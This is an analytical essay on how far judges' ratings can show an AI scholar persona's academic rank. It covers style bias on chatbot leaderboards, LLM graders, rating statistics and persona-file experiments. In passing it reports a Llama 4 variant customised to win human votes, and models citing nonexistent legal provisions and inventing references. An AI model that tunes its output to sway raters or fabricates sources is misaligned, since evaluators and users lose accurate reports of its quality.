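Public leaderboards have the largest collections of human judgements about machine-written text, and their operators now try to subtract the effect of style. The best known began as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site then estimates a strength for every model from all the votes. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the estimated chance that A wins is:

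P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give 50%. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind the site, explains how it added style to this formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's. LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, so 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short, and then normalises the result for comparison with other features. The regression estimates g together with the models' strengths. If voters choose longer answers more often than those strengths would predict, g is positive, and a model that wins by writing at length loses some of its estimated strength. LMSYS added similar terms for headers, bold type and lists.

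Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. For two models of equal strength, an increase of one unit on the normalised length scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, which was enough to change some models' standings considerably.

| Model | Rank before | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
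|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed in first place after the adjustment, and the changes in rank among the others make the effect look bigger than it was. Five models had tied for sixth before the adjustment, and when models are that close, a small change in strength can move one many places.

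The adjustment can also remove credit that a model has earned, since LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may be better, for example because they explain their reasoning. The votes alone cannot show how much of the preference for length is a preference for content. The regression also treats style as a fixed bonus, whatever the answer contains. If style instead makes votes less sensitive to content, as engaging delivery did to the students' ratings, the regression would not detect this.

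Education does not seem to make voters indifferent to style. More than half the users of a rival leaderboard had an advanced or professional degree. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. These figures are not adjusted for any tendency of better models to write more. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But most of their questions were everyday ones, so they were mostly not judging as experts.

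Tone also affects ratings. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When it adjusted for tone and emojis, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was among the models that fell in the rankings. Developers have a reason to work on whatever raises their ratings when those ratings matter, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference".

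These numbers don't transfer easily to other kinds of judging. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site did not adjust its search leaderboard for style, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Since the effect differed between two kinds of question on one website, it may also differ for professors reading referee reports.

### When trained writers changed their preference

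Professional judges of prose might be harder to impress. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and several language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers without creative writing training made the same kind of blind comparison.

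At first the models had only instructions and examples. Later the researchers trained ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They report the results as odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 favours the machine.

| Readers and question | Instructions and examples | Trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers, likeness to the author | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
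| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, likeness to the author | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The percentages show how often readers chose the machine's passage. Those on the right are the researchers' own estimates, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way. The percentages are easier to interpret than the odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human and so equal the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the machine about three times, not eight, for each time they chose the human.

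On quality, the trained writers went from choosing the machine about a quarter of the time to choosing it 58% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 63%). Their final preference for the machine was mild, but the rise of about 30 percentage points is much more striking.

Chakrabarty and colleagues think the training removed habits that had made the model's text recognizable as machine-written. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages generated before the training but 3% of those generated after it. Before the training, passages that the detector scored as more machine-made also did worse with the trained writers. Stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that link, so most of it remains unexplained.

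The effect of style alone is probably smaller than 30 points. The human and machine writers worked from the same detailed content instructions, but they still had to choose images, details and a point of view, and training on an author's books could have improved those choices too. The earlier passages also aren't fully comparable, since they came from three models imitating 50 authors.

More importantly, liking a passage of fiction differs from judging scholarship. Judges of literary prose are supposed to assess the wording to a large extent, and they can't check a paragraph in the style of Han Kang against an account book. If the Hallam persona writes a beautiful report that mistakes official prices for market prices, the report is bad, and a panel that prefers it for its prose has made an error. The writers who came to prefer the machine's passages made no comparable error.

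The experiment suggests that experts' objections to machine writing can depend on stylistic habits that training removes. So a professor who dismisses a persona's report because it reads like a chatbot's may not have found any flaw in its reasoning.

### What specialists notice when they check

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three language models the written test that Poland sets for members of its National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment in an invented case. The official examining committee marked the judgments out of 90 for substance and out of 10 for style and language. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark them, giving it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

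| Model | Substance: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Style: committee | Style: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o's style scores were close to the committee's for the two stronger models but far too high for Bielik, a small Polish model. Its scores for substance were not close for any of the three. The committee gave every model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, partly because some of the cited provisions did not exist or did not apply, while GPT-4o gave each model 28. This fits the finding in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) that models acting as judges give style more weight than factual accuracy.

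The models in this examination are now old, so their marks are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the jury's behaviour is more useful. Karp and colleagues report that the polish at first misled the jury too, and that on closer reading the jury saw that the reasoning was often wrong. One judge said of GPT-4.1's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". So the same experts could have given a very different verdict if they had only skimmed the work.

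This is also the best evidence here that specialists can avoid being swayed by style. The committee recognised competent language and still gave every judgment a failing mark by a wide margin. But it had advantages over a typical panel, including a marking scheme that gave style only a tenth of the marks and a case with a known solution. Its members' comments about AI also suggest they knew AI had written the judgments, which may have made them more suspicious.

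Even specialists who are looking for faults don't check everything. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists questioned a language model about their own papers. They gave their reactions aloud as they read the answers for the first time, and compared the answers with the papers.

All ten scientists noticed, unprompted, that the model had misinterpreted something in their papers. One also asked how a type of optical component is made and got a largely true account of its properties and uses instead. The scientist commented that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

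Only one of the ten scientists deliberately checked whether the citations were real. A scientist caught another mistake only by chance, after seeing errors in their own name. The researchers then gave the scientists a checklist of typical faults. The results table lists eight scientists who found invented citation details at that stage, although the text names only five. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists had overlooked these errors because checking references is tedious in a timed session and they did not know that models invent them.

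Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The scientists used the checklist on answers they had already read once, so the second reading may also have helped. The model was also small by current standards. Still, a well-formed reference to a nonexistent paper is a good example of style passing for substance. Academics assessing a scholar persona might miss such a reference for the same reasons.

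### How large an effect to expect from senior academics

The leaderboard figures suggest that when two texts have similar substance and the judges don't or can't check them, the one with the more appealing style wins perhaps 55% to 65% of the time. This range is a rough estimate because the comparisons on those sites didn't hold content fixed. The trained writers' preferences moved further, but they were judging prose.

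Adding judges reduces the influence of one judge's odd taste, but it would not remove an effect of this size if all the judges share it. A larger panel would favor the shared preference more often. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of preferring the more polished of two equally sound reports. If they vote independently, a majority of a three-person panel will prefer it about 65% of the time, and a majority of a fifteen-person panel about 79% of the time.

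Specialists who check the substance should be harder to sway, and the Polish committee showed that they can fail a polished text. But we don't know how much style would still affect their marks, because none of these experiments gave senior academics the same scholarly argument in two styles and asked for a mark or a rank. A panel could test this by rewriting some of the answers in neutral prose. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the prose of Deng and Liu's bots had no effect on their assessors' recommendations or raised them by a whole rank.

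Style and substance are also harder to separate in scholarship than on a leaderboard. When Hallam distinguishes scarcity from dearth, she uses a favourite phrase and makes a point about the evidence, so a panel that rewards the distinction may be responding to good history. In fields such as critical heritage studies, where much of the work is drawing distinctions, judges could reasonably regard clear wording as part of the argument.

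Senior academics may prefer a different style from other readers. Leaderboard voters favour long answers, but eight of the ten scientists who questioned the model about their own papers complained, unprompted, that its answers were too wordy.

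## What can high ratings from a few judges say about academic rank?

Even if the raters judged the scholar-bots only on substance and not on style, their ratings could still be poor evidence of academic rank. Most ratings were close to the top of the scale, there were very few raters, and no point on any of the scales represented the work of a Senior Lecturer.

### Eight sevens and two sixes

The ten students Deng and Liu surveyed gave the bots an average of 6.8 out of 7 for reliability of information. Nobody gave less than 6, so eight students must have answered 7 and two 6. A much better system could have raised the average by only 0.2, to the maximum of 7.

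This is a ceiling effect, where scores are so close to the top of a scale that they no longer separate better work from worse. Suppose the same ten students had all given a professor a 7. Eight would have rated her level with the bot and two higher. If those two had been equally likely to favour either one, both would still have favoured the professor a quarter of the time. So even the highest possible ratings would be no real evidence that she was better than the bot.

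The scale has more room at the bottom. If the students had given plain GPT-5.4 an average of 4, the survey would have shown that they clearly preferred the bot. But they did not rate the plain model, and if it had also averaged 6.8, the survey could not have shown which was better.

Something similar happened in *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models for online counselling. Assessors rated both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer, generally more capable GPT-4o "Good" 73% of the time. They also ranked the outputs within each category, which separated models with equal shares of "Good" ratings. Two models tied on 54%, for example, had average ranks of 4.26 and 5.19. The categories alone separated most of the weaker models well enough, with shares of "Good" ratings ranging from 39% down to 5%.

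Deng and Liu advise caution about small differences between the students' ratings. Yet they note that comparing theories, the most common use of the bots, had one of the highest average ratings, 6.689, and conclude that students valued the bots most for this kind of work. The average for all ten students was 6.680. Nine of the ten had used the bots to compare theories, so the gap of 0.009 is entirely due to the tenth student, whose average was 6.6.

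### Three judges and six recommendations

Deng and Liu describe the six rank recommendations as independent, but each of the three academics made two of them. An academic who is generous to one bot will probably be generous to the other, especially because the bots share a base model. The study therefore has a sample of three for estimating how other academics would rate the bots.

None of the three put either bot below Senior Lecturer. Let p be the share of similar academics who would have done so. The chance that a panel of three includes none of them is (1 − p)³, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

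p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

So up to 63% of such academics might have recommended a lower rank. The most likely figure is much lower, but a unanimous panel of three can't rule out 63%. Treating the six recommendations as independent would lower the bound to 39% without adding any judges. With ten unanimous judges, the bound would be 26%, and it would take 59 to get it below 5%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using 3/n, where n is the sample size, to estimate the upper limit of the true rate for samples of more than 30. For three judges, this shortcut gives an upper limit of 100%, so the exact formula is needed.

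The formula also assumes that the judges are a random sample. Deng and Liu's main text does not explain how they recruited the three academics. People who agree to assess a bot may be more sympathetic to the idea, or more suspicious of it, than their colleagues are, and the 63% figure does not account for either bias.

One judge's mark can also be very noisy. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated 140 samples of second-language speech. On average, two raters' scores correlated at only about 0.39. A single rater's fluency score had a reliability of 0.37, where 1 would mean no random error, while the average of all 80 raters reached about 0.98. By the standard formula for averaging raters, the average of three would reach about 0.64.

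Senior academics reading referee reports might agree more than this, or less. Deng and Liu's records don't show which, because some of their assessors gave marks and others wrote only comments.

### Strict judges, lenient judges and general impressions

Averaging does not correct for a panel that is too lenient as a whole. Researchers use "leniency" for a judge's tendency to give high marks and "severity" for the tendency to give low ones. They have often taken an average above the middle of the scale as a sign of leniency. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) point out that this assumes average performance belongs in the middle, whereas employers try to raise it by hiring good people. High marks for the bots could therefore reflect good work or lenient judges.

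To measure severity, researchers need more than one judge to mark the same performance. In a British examination for physicians, two examiners watch every encounter with a patient and mark it separately. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed the marks that 1,259 examiners gave 10,145 candidates in this examination. They attributed 87% of the systematic variation to differences between candidates and 12% to differences in examiners' severity.

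Adjusting for how strict each examiner was would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. That is a fairly small share, but each candidate had ten examiners, so strict and lenient ones partly cancelled out. With a panel of three, they would cancel out much less.

McManus and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the judges together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as:

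log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

For referee reports, the terms would have these meanings:

- P_nijk is the probability that judge j gives report n the mark k on criterion i, and P_nij(k−1) is the probability of the next mark down.
- θ_n is the quality of the report.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion, since high marks may be harder to earn for originality than for clarity.
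- α_j is the judge's severity.
- τ_k is the threshold for mark k, or how hard it is to get that mark instead of the one below.

Suppose a report by the Hallam persona has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 is 0.5. For a lenient judge with a severity of −1, the right-hand side is 1.5, so if the judge gives either a 4 or a 5, the chance of a 5 is 82%. For a strict judge with a severity of +1, the corresponding chance for the same report is 38%.

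Real judges can differ by more than this. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model*, 55 people rated six candidates for the post of chief resident, and their estimated severities ranged from −2.17 to 2.26. Five raters gave every candidate the top mark on every question they answered, so their marks contain no information about which candidate was best.

The model can separate severity from quality only when the judges' marks are linked. McManus and colleagues explain that two groups of examiners who work in different cities can't be compared until some examiner has worked with both. Deng and Liu's three academics could in principle be compared with one another, because they all assessed both bots. But they assessed no human work, so nothing links the bots to academics of known rank.

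If we lower the quality of both bots by 1 and the severity of all three judges by 1, θ − α in the equation stays the same, and so do the predicted marks. The marks therefore fit excellent bots with ordinary judges exactly as well as ordinary bots with lenient judges. To tell which explanation is right, we would need the same judges to mark work by people of known rank.

Agreement among the judges would not establish a scholar's academic rank. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark student essays. All the models matched the order of the human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Having a model mark the same essay again made its scores more stable but not more accurate. Likewise, three academics who share a lenient standard will agree with one another and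 will probably give similar marks if asked again.

Separate marks for separate qualities may also add less information than they seem to, because a judge's general impression can change the rating of each quality. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed people one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. People who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

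The student survey may contain a similar effect. If each student's five ratings of the bots had been unrelated, the students' averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.25. The reported figure is 0.41, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between the ratings. This could mean that students who liked the bots overall gave them high marks for everything, or that the bots really served some students better in every respect.

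The academic who marked Scholar B's bot on 15 separate points gave a 4 or 5 on 14 of them and a 3 for how well the lecture would stand up to questions. The 3 suggests that this reviewer did more than repeat a general impression. But all 15 marks reflect how strictly one person marks, so they are much weaker evidence than marks from 15 people.

### What a Senior Lecturer does

Even an accurate rating of quality would not by itself establish a scholar's rank. The table lists the expectations for teaching and research staff at Level C (Senior Lecturer) in the award published by the Fair Work Ombudsman. It also shows what a judge could learn about each one from referee reports, comments on a thesis proposal and lecture scripts.

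| Expectation at Level C | What the texts can show |
|---|---|
| Original contributions that expand knowledge or practice | A little, if a text happens to contain a new and sound idea |
| A significant contribution to the discipline at national level | Nothing, because this depends on the work's effect on other people |
| A major role or significant leadership in scholarly, research or professional activities | Nothing |
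| A significant contribution to a department's research, teaching and administration | Some preparation for teaching, but no teaching or administration |
| Coordination of a large degree programme or several smaller ones, where required | Nothing |

The award distinguishes Level C (Senior Lecturer) from Level B (Lecturer) mainly by the reach of a person's contribution and the responsibility they carry. A Level B academic teaches and does research independently, and may lead other staff. The descriptors don't imply that a Senior Lecturer writes better referee reports than a Lecturer. Many Lecturers referee very well, while plenty of professors submit short, hurried reports.

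Deng and Liu reply to part of this by saying that their strictest assessor went no higher than Senior Lecturer because records were missing, not because the work was poor. This is a fair defence of the bots' work. A referee report isn't worse just because its author has never won a grant, and even the most cautious assessors insisted that Scholar B's bot was clearly above Lecturer level.

But if missing records determined the recommendation, a better bot would have received the same one. The strictest assessor's verdict is separately capped at Senior Lecturer, so it can't show how good the work was beyond that level.

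Another assessor recommended Professor for Scholar A's bot. The two may have agreed on the work's quality and disagreed only about whether work without a record can earn a senior title. The spread from Senior Lecturer to Professor is therefore weak evidence of how far the academics disagreed on quality.

A narrower claim would avoid much of this difficulty. The academics could judge whether a referee report was as good as those Senior Lecturers usually write, but they would need a standard for referee reports, which the study did not set.

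### Deciding what is good enough

Medical schools and professional bodies regularly have to set such standards. *Standard setting* defines a standard as the boundary between people who perform well enough and those who do not. In the Angoff method, one of the most widely used, each expert judge imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Judges who find this difficult can imagine 100 borderline students and estimate how many would succeed, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

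For a referee report, the questions could be the known faults in a manuscript. Hallam's manuscript counts one harvest twice and treats official prices as market prices. If the judges think that 90 of 100 barely adequate Senior Lecturers would notice the first fault and 60 would notice the second, the pass mark is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 faults out of two, so in practice a report would have to find both. The judges must commit to these figures before they see the persona's report, so that they can't lower the standard to fit a report they like.

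Judges who set a pass mark have to imagine a borderline candidate, and they imagine different people. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, had ten lecturers set a pass mark for a 120-question medical examination after two hours of training. The lecturers' marks ranged from 59% to 81%. A student with the average score of 74.6% would have passed under seven of those marks and failed under three.

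The ten lecturers' average pass mark was 69%, with a reliability of 0.74. Kassab and colleagues estimated that reliability would be 0.53 with four judges and 0.85 with 20. Three academics would therefore be too few to set a dependable standard, even if each were an excellent judge of the work.

Other methods start from actual performances. Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, compared three methods for a procedure that delivers medicine to newborns' lungs through a thin tube. Five experts using the Angoff method set the pass mark at 70.6%. The contrasting groups method set it at 66%, where the score curve for six experienced doctors crossed the curve for 34 novices.

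For the borderline group method, two assessors sorted performances into fail, borderline and pass. The pass mark should be the average score of the borderline group. Rostoker and colleagues give this as 63.4%, but that appears to be a mistake, because in their results 63.4% is the average for all 40 performances. The 13 borderline ones average 29.42 out of 50, or about 59%. With that correction, the pass marks from the three methods differ by nearly 12 percentage points, so anyone who reports that a persona passed should also report how the organisers set the pass mark.

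The contrasting-groups method would suit the claim about rank best, because it would show whether refereeing differs between ranks. Suppose judges mark anonymous reports out of 100, Lecturers average 62, Senior Lecturers average 68, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow normal curves, the curves cross at 65, which becomes the pass mark. About 38% of reports by Senior Lecturers would then fail, and about 38% of reports by Lecturers would pass. A persona that scored 67 would pass, but so would many Lecturers.

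### Is "no significant difference from professors" enough?

If a study includes human work for comparison, researchers might hope to report no significant difference between a persona and professors. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* why this does not mean the two are equal. The difference may be too small to matter, or it may be large but the study had too little data to detect it.

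Suppose 24 historians each mark a different anonymous report out of 100. The twelve reports by the Hallam persona average 71, and the twelve by professors average 74. The standard deviation is 10 in both groups, so the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/12) = 4.08. The three-mark difference is 0.73 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.47. This is far from significant, but with so few reports even an eight-mark difference would not have been significant.

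An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that an important difference exists, and asks whether the data rule it out. The researchers must first choose the smallest difference that would matter, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls the smallest effect size of interest. Suppose the historians choose five marks. They then run two one-sided tests:

- Is the persona at least five marks worse? (−3 + 5) / 4.08 = 0.49, with a p-value of 0.31.
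- Is it at least five marks better? (−3 − 5) / 4.08 = −1.96, with a p-value of 0.03.

To establish equivalence, both p-values must be below 0.05. The historians can rule out that the persona is five marks better than the professors, but not that it is five marks worse. The 90% confidence interval for the difference also fails to establish equivalence, because it runs from −10 to +4 and would have to fit between −5 and +5. The persona could be ten marks worse than the professors.

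Now suppose the historians collect 150 reports of each kind and find the same averages and spread. The 90% interval shrinks to about −4.9 to −1.1, which lies within the five-mark margin, so the persona counts as equivalent. But the ordinary test now has a p-value of about 0.01, so the persona is also significantly worse. Both results can hold because the difference is real but smaller than the historians had decided would matter.

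The conclusion depends on the margin, and Tomek and colleagues stress that researchers should state it prominently and justify it. For academic rank, the margin has to be smaller than the usual gap between neighbouring ranks. With a margin of seven, the average Lecturer in the invented marks would count as equivalent to the average Senior Lecturer.

Kassab and colleagues also had five language models set a pass mark, and called it comparable to the lecturers' mark because the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.21 to 2.91 percentage points. That supports equivalence if a difference of three points is too small to matter, but not if a difference of two points would matter. They specify no equivalence margin in their statistical methods.

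A ceiling can also make an equivalence test far too easy to pass. Suppose again that the ten students had given a professor only sevens. The bot's average would be 0.2 points lower, with a 90% interval for the difference from about −0.44 to +0.04. With a margin of half a point, the bot would pass as equivalent to the professor, however much better the professor was.

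## What does a model gain from a scholar's writings besides the voice?

Even if a panel showed that the Hallam persona referees as well as a typical Senior Lecturer, that skill might come from the base model. Deng and Liu published no results comparing their scholar-bots with the plain model. Kassis ran such a comparison for four AI researchers. Gu, Liu and colleagues ran a larger one, using papers by 217 AI researchers, in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026).

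### Twenty obscure questions

Kassis's tool, mimeo, gathers about 25 web sources on a person, extracts principles and quotations, and writes them up as a file. It discards any quotation it can't match to the source text. When Kassis switched this check off for three people, two of the 36 quotations in the finished files were invented and attributed to living researchers.

He tested files on Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. He ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, with the mimeo file, with a profile of similar length that another model had written from memory, with a one-line instruction to act as the expert, or with none of these. In some tests he added a keyword search that picked passages from mimeo's sources for each question.

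To measure knowledge access, he asked 20 questions, each about a remark from a single source. The correct answer to nearly every question was a characteristic phrase or quotation. Four AI models marked the answers against a key. The table shows how many answers the main grader marked correct, and the range across all four graders in how many answers attributed the wrong position to the expert.

| Material given to the model | Correct out of 20 | Wrong position |
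|---|---|---|
| mimeo file | 20 | 0 |
| Keyword search | 17 | 0–1 |
| Profile written from memory | 9 | 3–4 |
| One-line persona | 5 | 1–3 |
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |

The other graders gave keyword search 15 or 16, and none gave a condition without sources more than 10.

The perfect score means little, because Kassis took each question from the same extracted items that went into the file, so the file contained the answers. The scores of the other conditions are more informative. They show that the model did not know most of these remarks from its training, and that an ordinary search supplied most of what was missing.

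The file did better than the search on every question where the two differed, but there were only three to five such questions, depending on the grader, so its lead could be luck. Three differences would all favor the same side by chance a quarter of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. So the test shows that having the texts helps, but it doesn't settle whether distilling them into principles adds anything.

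Kassis repeated the test with three researchers whom the model knew less well. The model answered 17 of 18 questions with the file and six or seven without sources. Most academics are closer to this group than to Karpathy, so a file could help someone who wants to know what a particular heritage scholar has written.

The wrong answers suggest that a persona without sources can lead a model to misstate a scholar's views. When the question was what Kaiming He calls the most important discovery of deep learning, both wrong answers were residual connections, the network design for which he is best known. His answer in the source was that what a network learns on one task carries over to others. Without a persona, the model never attributed a wrong position on these 20 questions. Kassis stresses that all four graders found the same pattern. Because they marked the same answers, their agreement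 rules out an eccentric grader as the cause, but the pattern could still come from an unlucky set of questions.

### A voice that fades when there is work to do

Kassis then gave the model six short requests, such as planning a research agenda or advising a first-year doctoral student. AI judges had to say which of the four experts the model was imitating. They were right between 63% and 96% of the time, depending on the judge and the kind of persona. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so one line of instruction was enough to make an expert recognisable.

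He repeated the requests with about 7,000 characters of measurements, constraints and organisational records attached. Correct identifications fell by 20 percentage points for the one-line persona, 18 for the profile written from memory and 23 for the mimeo file, from about 78% to 55%. The judges also had to read the extra material, so some of the drop may reflect their divided attention rather than a change in the answers.

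In separate engineering tasks that supplied their own code and data, judges identified the expert behind the mimeo file only 25% to 31% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A referee also works from supplied material, so Hallam's voice might be fainter in a report on a manuscript than in a conversation about history. But Hallam has far more to say about grain prices than Richard Sutton has about reviewing a software interface. Deng and Liu gave their bots tasks in the scholars' own field, and the assessors noticed a clear difference between the bots.

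Kassis also asked the AI judges which of two answers better reflected the expert's way of reasoning. The mimeo file received 37%, 41%, 47% or 51% of the vote, depending on the judge. Two judges significantly preferred the personas without sources, and the other two had no clear preference. Kassis hypothesizes that a judge may be comparing each answer with its own stereotype of the expert, which resembles the one the model used to write the persona. Similarly, human experts rejected Dennett's own answer about robots because it didn't fit the Dennett they remembered.

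### When the expert's judgement is already common knowledge

Both of Kassis's tests of judgement were too easy. Four of the engineering tasks contained 21 errors planted to see whether a reviewer would find them. One was a training program that let test data leak into the training data. The model found 94% to 97% of these errors in every condition, even with no persona, so loading a file could hardly have improved its score. The results do rule out a ten-point loss from loading the file.

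The other test had 16 decisions, each of which depended on a principle from one expert's work but never mentioned the expert. In one, an engineer has a 100-layer network that will not train properly and must choose between adjusting its settings further and rebuilding it with residual connections. The model made the expected choice in 15 or 16 of the decisions, for the expected reasons, regardless of which material it had.

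Rebuilding the network was once Kaiming He's original idea, but any competent engineer would now suggest it. When a scholar persuades a field, the base model learns the scholar's judgement from everyone else who has adopted it. This makes it awkward to use famous scholars to test whether judgement transfers. The judgements that still set them apart are often ones their colleagues have not accepted, and some of those will be wrong, like Hallam's excessive distrust of tithe records.

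Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that publishes mimeo, and he wrote the tasks and the answer keys. This is less worrying because the results don't make the product look good. Its only clear lead over a search of the same sources could be due to chance. The study's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It covers one model and four experts with one file each, and no human who knew the experts' work judged the answers.

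### Predicting a researcher's next approach

Gu and colleagues tried to make the test harder by moving each researcher to a new topic. They sorted each researcher's first-author papers by topic, set aside the most recent topic as the test, and used the earlier ones as the researcher's history. A model then received a new research problem and had to propose an approach and a solution, which the grader compared with what the researcher had done. Of the 217 researchers, the main experiments used 100 whose papers human annotators had prepared.

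In one case, the researcher's earlier work included a paper on how well language models understand sentences joined by "and" or "or", and the new problem was whether a strong language model can teach a weaker one. Copying the old method would help a model little here, but the researcher's way of framing problems might still be useful.

The researchers varied what the model saw before it answered:

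- no history, which shows what the base model proposes unaided;
- another researcher's papers, which show whether any academic reading matter would do;
- the researcher's own papers on earlier topics, which are the real test;
- the researcher's other papers on the latest topic, which are likely to share its methods and vocabulary;
- the researcher's actual motivation and core idea for the new paper, leaked to the model to show how high the scores can go.

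A small AI model, GPT-5-nano, graded each proposal from 1 to 5 for similarity to the actual paper. It also gave each proposal five marks for consistency with the researcher's habits of thought: how they frame problems, which trade-offs they prefer, how they argue, what vocabulary they use and which approaches they avoid. The last column averages these five marks for GPT-5.1.

| What GPT-5.1 saw | Similarity to the actual paper | Habits of thought |
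|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.64 | 4.18 |
| Another researcher's papers | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| Own papers, earlier topics | 3.62 | 4.22 |
| Own papers, latest topic | 3.72 | 4.40 |
| Leaked core idea | 3.99 | 4.50 |

Gu and colleagues found that models score higher when given the researcher's own earlier papers than when given a stranger's, and they take this as evidence that models respond to individual cues. For GPT-5.1 the gap is 0.12. But part of that gap arises because a stranger's papers lowered the score below its level with no history. Compared with no history, the researcher's own papers added less than 0.05 to the marks for habits of thought and slightly reduced similarity to the actual paper. Leaking the core idea to the model added 0.32.

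These scores also cast doubt on the grader, GPT-5-nano. Its instructions reserve a 3 for work that any researcher in the field could have written and a 4 for work that captures the core of this researcher's thinking. Yet GPT-5.1 averaged more than 4 both when it was given nothing by the researcher and when it was given only someone else's papers. GPT-5-nano probably gave high marks to good research proposals regardless of whom they resembled, though GPT-5.1 may instead have remembered some of the actual papers from its training.

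The two highest rows have another problem. An AI model built the profile of each researcher's habits by starting from the actual test paper and looking for its roots in earlier work, so a proposal that matched that paper's content could earn marks for matching the researcher's thinking. The researcher's recent papers and the leaked idea both make such a match easier.

### What three doctoral students saw

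Three senior doctoral students also rated proposals for 100 papers in each condition, one paper per researcher.

| Model and history | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Imitates earlier research | Attempts to transfer thinking but fails | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, latest topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
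| Qwen3-235B, latest topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |

The students found successful transfer in 0% to 4% of cases, whereas the AI grader's average score was over 4 out of 5. The students' judgment is easier to believe when they say a proposal merely reuses an old method, because that is visible in the text. It is much harder to tell a failed attempt to think like someone from a successful one.

The students' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If this kappa covers all the ratings in the table, two students chose the same category about 67% of the time, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Since they hardly ever chose "succeeds", the kappa is very little evidence of whether they could agree on what success looks like.

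A human comparator would have helped here. If the students had rated the researchers' own approaches in the same way, without knowing whose they were, we would know how often outsiders can recognise real continuity of thought. A score of 4% for a model would be fairly good if the students recognised it in only 10% of genuine cases, but very poor if they recognised it in 90%.

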